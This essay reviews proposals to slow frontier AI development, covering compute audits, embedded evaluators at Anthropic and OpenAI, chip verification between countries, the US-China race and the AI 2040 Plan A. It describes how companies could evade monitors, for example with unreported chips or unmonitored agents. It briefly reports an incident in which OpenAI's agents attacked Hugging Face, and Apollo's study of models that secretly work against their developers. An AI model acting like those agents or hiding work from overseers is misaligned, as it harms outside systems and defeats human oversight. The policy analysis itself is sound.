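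Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. By September, Amodei was asking for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, a smaller request than permission for a joint pause. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

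Critics see little need for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may well be true of sharing test results or methods for containing agents, but an agreement to stop training is much closer to the limits on output that courts condemn.

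Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution. If the law required every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed a certain threshold, the companies would not need a deal with one another. It would also change the choice in the payoff table, because a company that continued alone would face the state's penalties as well as its rival's response. In June Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming soon. Since then, lawmakers have introduced the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 27, but neither would require every developer to stop when one company's model failed a test. SB 27 comes closer to a joint slowdown, since its compute cap and waiting period would apply to all the largest developers from the same day.

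## Checking that developers have really slowed down

Compute caps, waiting periods and joint pauses work only if companies obey them. To check, an inspector has to find out how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. Their use is the hardest to establish, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon.

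### Why nearly every restriction depends on watching chips

Lifland thinks auditors must establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company isn't using other chips they can't see. Without the second check, a company could follow the rules in one building and break them in another.

This also applies to rules that aren't written in terms of compute. To enforce a deployment lag, auditors would have to know which model each of a company's research jobs was using, and check that the company wasn't evading the rule through its customers or by using a rival's new model. Even then, a single unmonitored group of chips running the new model could defeat the rule.

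Safety requirements have the same weakness. A company could monitor all its agents on the chips auditors knew about and leave agents on other chips unmonitored. If the company failed a safety test and had to stop training, someone would have to check all its data centres to confirm that it had stopped.

Lifland makes an exception for an order to switch the chips off, which inspectors can check without knowing what each computing job was for. Milder restrictions therefore need more intrusive checks than a shutdown does, although they cost companies and customers much less.

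### How a compute disclosure would work

Lifland calls the audited reports "verified compute allocation disclosures". Larsen and Dean describe how a company would produce one:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log records who started it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any agents or further jobs it launched. For customer work, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output later goes into training.
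2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into categories. The company converts different kinds of chip into a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. Every two weeks, say, the company publishes the shares, along with its methods, the likely size of any error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

The table applies Larsen and Dean's example shares to an imaginary company with 100,000 identical chips. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the company has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for.

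| Use | Share | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 21.5 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 6.4 |
| Serving customers, with output the company trains on | 2% | 0.7 |
| Other research | 4% | 1.3 |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 1.3 |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 |

Auditors can check whether the logs add up to this total. If the logs covered only 30 million chip-hours, the missing 3.6 million would equal about 10,700 chips running for the whole two weeks. Auditors could also compare the idle figure with electricity records, since idle chips use much less power than busy ones.

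The company could still mislead readers by how it counts. Suppose it uses 60,000 older chips for customers and 40,000 newer ones for research. Counting chips gives a research share of 40%, but if each newer chip does three times as much work as an older one, the true share is 67%. This is why Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

Each company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects, which could expose mislabelled research. If 5% of the compute outside the capabilities category had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the true figure was 1%, the chance would be only 26% for one report but 84% over six reports, which would cover 12 weeks. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

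Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Auditors could see how much compute these customers used but not what they used it for, so they could miss research done through this service. Executives might also lie, or staff might hide work from them. Larsen and Dean think a legal penalty would help with both problems, because a chief executive liable for a false report would check it more carefully.

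Larsen and Dean suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires companies to publish. The maximum penalty under that law is only $1 million, so they would move the reports into financial filings or a stricter law as soon as possible. SB 27 would require reports, but independent checks would not begin until October 2028.

### Finding the chips a company does not report

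A company can leave chips out of its logs, so auditors need other evidence of how many it has, such as purchase records, rental contracts and visits to data centres. The public knows little about how many chips companies have. State of AI's *Compute Index* adds up the chip clusters that companies and governments have announced, but some of its totals are minimums because owners do not disclose all their chips.

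Contracts disclosed in stock market filings could help an auditor check whether a company had left rented chips out of its reports. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although they believe the rules require it. They want the contracts disclosed for the sake of investors.

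### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditors need access to a company's systems and staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders some of that access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. METR sent six people, who have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

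Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove confidential information. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November report, which includes a table describing what METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence.

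OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their tasks and terms vary:

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
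| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

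In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the agreement allows. However, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

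The rules on talking to employees have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes its right to explain publicly the limits on its work, but it can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

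In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. For checking a slowdown, though, the bigger limitation is that none of the four partners is auditing OpenAI's compute. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also be a serious problem, since a company that broke a slowdown would most likely do it with models the public had never seen.

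METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because it measured how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic says some information, such as compute, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and prefers to show it to evaluators who publish their conclusions. An embedded evaluator could therefore confirm that a company had stayed below a cap without revealing how the company divided its compute. Rivals would have less reason to object to this kind of check, but outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

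Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to be present throughout development. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught the faults behind the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who arrived at the end would also learn little about how much research had gone into a model.

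Evaluators also need their own money and compute. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing used in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A company that pays for its own inspection could limit it by paying for less. Stan also reported in September that California had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification could set a minimum standard of competence, but it would come too late for a slowdown that began in 2027.

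### Employees who report cheating

Employees may notice breaches that auditors would miss, such as a team doing capabilities research under another name. Their reports are most useful for exposing large secret projects. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If AI agents do most of the work and only 5 people know, the chance falls to 23%. Automating research could therefore weaken this check when it is most needed.

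Protection from dismissal and lawsuits makes people more likely to speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* invites staff to report breaches of laws on AI safety, intentional breaches of the company's own safety policies, and retaliation. Breaking an informal promise to slow down might not fit any of these categories, though staff can also raise concerns the policy does not list. Making the promise part of a law or a written company policy would remove the doubt.

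Under an internal whistleblowing policy, employees report suspected cheating to the company that may be doing it. They also need a legal right to take evidence, including confidential evidence, to a regulator or an embedded evaluator. The regulator would then need the power to inspect the company, because otherwise the company could deny the accusation and nobody could check.

### Whether training is easier to hide than a missile silo

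Checks between countries are harder, since a government may help its companies cheat. Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's June essay that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, however, argues that training is hard to hide for now because it needs so much hardware and power.

A rough calculation helps compare the two claims. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice, and uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. For the last column, suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year.

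| Chips | Power | Time to train a 10^25 FLOP model | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 290 days | 32 days |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 3 days | 8 hours |

A site with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites could detect the building, its cooling equipment and its heat, and the electricity supplier would also know about the site. Such a site is probably no easier to hide than a missile silo. A site with 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary industrial building, but would need most of a year to train one model. A secret project would also need compute for experiments, so it would take longer than the times in the table.

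Favaro and Clark are right that it is hard to tell what a known data centre is being used for. Inspectors who find a missile silo know its purpose, but a data centre has many legitimate uses. A satellite image may show that the chips are running, but not whether they are training a model or serving customers.

A complete shutdown is much easier to verify than a partial one, because a data centre that has shut down gives off very little heat. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technology for checking what chips are doing is not ready to use. Like Fist and colleagues, David thinks a treaty today would probably mean closing data centres. Better technology would let them reopen for permitted work, which would make a treaty less costly and easier to accept.

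### Which checks between countries work today

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025) rated the readiness of dozens of measures. A high rating meant that no technological obstacle remained, a medium rating meant that real-world use would take significant effort, and a low rating meant that not even a working prototype existed. The third column gives the paper's rating for each measure it assessed.

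| Check | What it would show | Rating in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales and shipments | Who received new chips | High | Works in part, but smuggling continues |
| Inspecting known data centres | How many chips are there and whether they are on | High | Works if the host country agrees |
| Satellite and electricity monitoring | Where large data centres are | Not rated | Works for large sites, less well for small or underground ones |
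| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | Low | Needs development |
| Network monitoring and repeated calculations | Whether chips are training a model | Not rated separately | Needs development |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Whether a user has stayed within a limit | Low | Needs development |
| Chips that destroy themselves after a breach | They would stop forbidden use, not just report it | Not rated separately | Speculative |

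A check with a high rating can still fail in practice. Governments know how to track shipments, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. But *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. The likely routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also traced the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

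A register of new chips could still become useful quickly, because most of the world's AI chips are recent. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) puts the growth of total chip capacity at more than 300% a year since 2022, meaning it has at least quadrupled each year. If this continued and a register covered every new chip, unregistered chips would make up 25% of capacity after one year and about 6% after two. But the older chips would still work, and 6% of a very large total could be enough for a secret project.

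Developers could also use the chips themselves to help prove where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second would show that the chip was less than 150 kilometres away. PauseAI estimates that such checks could be accurate to within tens of kilometres. That could be enough to show that a chip had left the country, but not to identify the building it was in.

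Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by copying the data that enters and leaves a data centre, then recalculating a random sample of the model's answers on computers they trust. If the results matched, the chips had probably done the work the company reported. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so limiting this traffic would also make secret training harder.

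*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that recalculation could leave less than 0.01% of a data centre's output available for hidden messages. A data centre that sent out 10 terabytes a day could then hide less than 1 gigabyte a day, probably too little to supply another site with training data. The proposal might take a year to put in place, and developers might need at least another year to find a way round it. The second estimate assumes that AI is not rapidly speeding up research, but governments would be most likely to want a slowdown when it is.

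The UN brief is more optimistic, and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Inspectors who can enter the building could realistically measure the amount. They could also measure the allocation if the company opened its logs, but a foreign government might regard that as spying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that countries may not make an agreement at all if they can't tell whether the others are complying.

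### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these checks into a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. The paper compares the system to taxation. Governments would agree on a limit, much as a tax code sets the rules; chips and sellers would block most breaches in advance, as employers withhold tax before they pay wages; and inspectors would search for the rest, as auditors look for fraud.

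The blocking could happen inside the chips. Under one design, a chip would need a digital licence to perform a certain number of operations. To start a pause, the licensing authority would stop issuing new licences, and chips would stop working as their licences ran out. If every licence lasted 30 days, the pause would be complete within a month. Other designs would stop chips from joining large clusters or limit which models they could run.

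PauseAI believes a version that relied on changes to the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year. Barnett and colleagues also want governments to be able to halt AI development, yet they gave both software controls and controls built into chips their lowest rating. Their caution seems justified, because owners would have to update chips they already had, and a government might refuse to let a foreign authority switch off its data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

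The choice of limits matters too. They note that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster at the second limit would have 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier and could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days. A cluster a tenth of that size would fall below the second limit and still finish the run in a month, so regulators would have to watch clusters much smaller than that limit covers.

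### The supply chain for chips

It is easier to watch the factories that make AI chips than every building that might contain them. PauseAI describes a chain in which a few companies are very hard to replace:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Each costs about $200 million.
- Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors and lenses for those machines.
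- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-speed memory that the chips need.

Barnett and colleagues think that governments could close chip factories and verify the closures with existing technology, because satellites and electricity records would show whether the factories were operating. They describe a moratorium on chip production that rival countries could check without inspecting data centres. ASML's chipmaking machines can already be disabled remotely, a capability that exists mainly in case China invades Taiwan.

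A moratorium would not affect chips that companies already own, so the later it begins, the less time it gains. The chip supply chain may also become less concentrated. By 2024 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making AI chips without ASML's most advanced machines, though PauseAI estimated that it was about three years behind, and many of its chips were faulty.

### How spread-out training and better methods weaken the checks

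A secret project might divide its training among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a project would probably fail, partly because the United States and China could inspect suspicious sites at short notice and evidence from one site could expose the rest.

Dividing the work makes each site less visible but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding one large site, or 46% within a year. If the project used 20 small sites instead, each with a 0.5% chance of discovery a month, their chance of finding at least one within a year would be 70%. The project would benefit only if its sites were much harder to find than that, or if finding one revealed nothing about the others.

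A developer could also split a large job on rented chips into pieces that each fall below a legal limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this. Their approach relies on the cloud company's cooperation, so it would not help with chips the developer owns.

Better training methods are a more lasting problem, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Training has also become harder to define. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now use a lot of compute to generate data and improve models after pretraining, so a limit on a single large training run may miss much of this work.

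Al Ramiah and colleagues propose testing what models trained with a given amount of compute can do, and regularly lowering the limit as new models match old ones with less compute. Governments could also restrict research into better methods, but Barnett and colleagues note that this might mean monitoring researchers' computers or tracking where they work.

Each reduction would bring smaller computers under the rules. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, but think governments might have to monitor them if dangerous AI came to require very little compute or if powerful models had already spread. They rate the technology for this monitoring among the least ready.

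## Slowing down while other countries may not

Inspectors can check a foreign data centre only if the host government lets them in. If China refuses, the United States can still slow its own companies, but the Trump administration thinks that would be a mistake. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes his reason: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

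### The case against slowing down alone

A country that slows down alone gives up progress in AI and may get little safety in return. If advanced AI is dangerous no matter who builds it, a Chinese model could escape human control as easily as an American one. If people can control it, a slowdown by the United States alone would let China gain the economic and military benefits first. The United States might then never catch up, because once AI does most AI research, a small lead could quickly become very large.

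Two countries can face the same prisoner's dilemma as two companies, but no court or regulator has authority over them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) addresses readers who would like a slowdown, but concludes that a unilateral one doesn't work.

Bessent had already said in June that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Banks shares the worry that China is eroding the American lead, yet he co-sponsored the July amendment that would let AI companies coordinate a delay, so someone can worry about China's progress and still want the option of slowing down.

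The objection that other countries may not slow down is hard to answer if the slowdown is a long, unilateral halt. If the halt is shorter or partial, the strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the United States is and how fast China would catch up.

### How large the American lead is

Lifland and colleagues put the raw lead in capabilities at about 4 to 8 months in August 2026. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimated it at 6 to 9 months in November. Both estimates are judgements about the leading companies as a whole.

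Other estimates compare the test scores of closed models with those of models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) covers only cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores and found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

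| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 4 to 8 months | Overall capabilities of American and Chinese companies |
| Wang | 6 to 9 months | Leading American and Chinese laboratories |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity skills of open-weight and leading models |
| Raschka | About 3 months | General test scores of released models |

Raschka's figure leaves out models that American companies use only internally, so the real gap could be larger, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Test scores can overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it to do well on similar tests. A government planning a slowdown would be unwise to count on a lead of much more than six months.

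### Why catching up could take longer than the lead

Slowing American AI development would also slow Chinese development to the extent that it depends on copying. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered, whether published or stolen. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

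A simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose China is L months behind and has been advancing as fast as the United States. Let k be the share of its speed that it would keep without any new American work to copy. If the United States stopped, China would catch up in

L ÷ k

months. With a lead of 6 months and a follower at half speed, that is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months.

If American companies only slowed down, there would still be some new work to copy. Let r be their new speed as a fraction of the old one. China would then advance at k + (1 − k) × r, and the gap would close in

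L ÷ (k × (1 − r))

months. The last column of the table uses r = 0.48, the speed under a 15% compute cap in the earlier square-root example.

| Speed China keeps without copying | Time to catch up if the US stops | Time to catch up if the US slows to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24 months | 46 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 23 months |
| 75% | 8 months | 15 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |

With Raschka's three-month gap, all these times would halve. But if America began with a six-month lead and slowed to 48% of its earlier speed, China would need a year to catch up even if it copied nothing.

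### Testing the half-speed assumption

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that if the share is large, American companies could slow the world's progress without a treaty. It admits this is speculation based mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and proposes that researchers measure how much each foreign model owes to American ones.

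There is good reason to doubt that the share is close to 100%. *America First* itself notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American laboratories now use. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan explained that a chip shortage had forced Chinese companies to find their own ways of getting more from each chip.

Assuming that China would move at half speed is also too simple, because existing American models would still be available after American development stopped. A Chinese company could keep distilling a better American model until its own was just as good. In the worst case, China would close the six-month gap at full speed and only then slow to half speed. It would catch up after 6 months instead of 12, and after a year it would be 3 months ahead.

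American companies could prevent some of this by detecting customers who distill their models, or by keeping their best models private. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Bessent threatened in July to impose sanctions over distillation. A deployment lag could make the problem worse, because a Chinese rival could start learning from a new model while its developer is still waiting to use it in research.

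Theft matters even more. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign government's spies. If China can steal a finished model, racing ahead gives it a better model to steal. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might therefore have a larger lead when AI became superhuman.

### The nine-to-one advantage in compute

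In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Parrack (2026) argues that Americans worry about their lead in AI research when their lead in compute matters more. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that would take years to overcome, while its research lead is only a few months. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow its research, keep putting AI to use, and stay ahead in compute.

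Estimates of the ratio vary with what people count. Wang puts it at about seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three, but noted that the gap in computing power was larger.

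The ratio between individual companies matters more for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. That is about the square root of 3.5. The estimate also gives some support to the half-speed assumption, since a Chinese company that could copy nothing would work at about 53% (1/1.9) of the American speed.

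The same figures suggest how tight a cap on research compute could be. If both companies started out using 64% of their compute for research, the American company could cut its share to about 18% and still match the Chinese company's research speed. With a 15% cap, it would be about 91% as fast as the Chinese company. If it used about 37%, which is twice as much compute as the Chinese company uses for research, it would be 1.4 times as fast and still free up a lot of compute for safety and customers. These calculations ignore copying, which would help the Chinese company.

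Parrack would also use the compute to run more AI. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, China could put half a unit into research and half into deployment. The United States could match China's research with half a unit and have 8.5 left for deployment, 17 times as much as China. Parrack suggests that this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

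Having more models may not be enough, though. A more capable model may find a way into a computer system that no number of weaker models would notice, and in biology, defenders need factories as well as advice. The argument works best if the two countries' models stay roughly equal, so the speed of Chinese research still matters.

Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow progress much overall, because failures already cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months to forced pauses and a cancelled release in 2026. Avoiding such setbacks could make up for a short slowdown, but not for a cap that made a year's progress take more than two years.

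### Three ways the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Chinese companies compete with one another, but the government could force them to combine. If the largest American company had a quarter of American compute, it would have 2.25 units to China's one. Without a cap, it would do research about 1.5 times as fast as a pooled Chinese project. Under a 15% cap, it would be only about 73% as fast, and the cap would have to be about 28% for it to match the Chinese project's speed.

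In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, China never fully catches up with the United States, even after stealing American methods and models. The project's *Why America wins* explains that "it all comes down to compute". A capped American industry would lose part of the protection its compute provides, so the government should be ready to loosen the cap if China began to pool its chips.

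Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware was catching up but still faced major bottlenecks. For example, Huawei's network for connecting its AI chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. After the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other countries.

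Smuggling continues, however, and the longer a slowdown lasts, the more smuggling could erode America's lead in compute. If China's compute doubled each year relative to America's, a ninefold American lead would still be 4.5-fold after a one-year slowdown but would be nearly gone after a three-year one.

The last objection is that the United States might accidentally lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

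Ending a slowdown before China catches up requires the government to notice in time that the lead is shrinking. If officials planned to end the slowdown when the lead fell to two months, but had missed an unreleased Chinese model three months better than the public ones, China would already be ahead. Officials would need to plan to end the slowdown while the lead was still well above zero, and spend more on finding out what Chinese laboratories were doing. Ending a slowdown in a panic would also be dangerous, since companies would rush at the moment when AI was most capable.

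### Whether China would refuse

Bessent also claims that China won't pause. China is in a weaker position for an outright race, since four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which gives these figures, argues that China is pursuing a different strategy rather than racing to human-level AI, though some Chinese companies talk about reaching it.

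In November 2026, Chinese officials expressed more concern about the risks of AI. The essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Earlier that month, the economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the news site ifeng.

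None of this commits China to slowing down. The planning agency's standards could make AI safer without delaying it, and an essay is not a negotiating position. But the statements make Bessent's certainty hard to justify. The Center for American Progress argued before the September summit that it would be foolish not to test the diplomatic opening.

### The incident hotline

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, first steps that are much smaller than a slowdown. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and China's State Council, except that the White House used President Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)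 reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

Bessent added on 10 November that the two sides would warn each other directly about serious incidents, and that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador, urged the countries at the same New York dinner to put cooperation first and manage their differences.

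Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition to build better AI.

A hotline between the US and China could still prevent a disaster. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government, and a quick warning could have explained what was happening. But the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

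The channel would mainly help a future slowdown by giving both sides practice. It does not limit anyone's research or let either side inspect the other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The Institute for Progress would use the same dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

### American rules first

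The United States could slow its own companies first and negotiate afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox in an August 2026 interview that he now favoured this order. The US government can act without anyone else's consent, and slowing American companies would also slow the Chinese companies that copy them.

If the United States slowed down first, China might follow because it wants safe AI too. Even if China didn't, American officials would learn how to run audits and enforce limits, which would help them design a later agreement. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States tighten its limits if China adopts similar ones and relax them if China accelerates.

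By slowing down first, the United States would lose leverage, because China has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for an American slowdown that has already begun. A time limit would preserve some of that leverage. For example, Congress could impose a one-year cap and renew it only if China accepted a comparable one.

Lifland and colleagues think a unilateral slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Larsen and Dean would use the year gained by their 15% cap to put in place an international agreement such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

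### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* describes the order of events:

1. Each country declares its computing infrastructure.
2. The whole world pauses new training runs, probably by limiting chips to inference.
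3. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

Both countries would move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. They would then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), development would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts. AI systems at that level would work on alignment for several years inside closely guarded data centres.

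The plan assumes that China would agree partly because it also fears losing control of AI, and partly because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The plan also allows for the possibility that China would cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion.

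That last estimate depends on how good the inspectors are. Under the square-root rule, a project with 1.5% of the original compute would work at about 12% of the original speed, so a year's progress would take about eight years. With 10% of the compute, it would take about three. Better methods would shorten both times.

The agreement might also collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Because a collapse would release years of overhang, Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country disable the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes one version, in which the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages.

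*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract China to a deal to slow AI, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. It is difficult to imagine Congress accepting them. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better inspections would not settle that dispute.

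*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the plan describes in detail how the countries would monitor each other but barely covers how they would make joint decisions. For instance, they would have to agree on when to raise the capability ceiling, and each might want to raise it when its own companies were ready.

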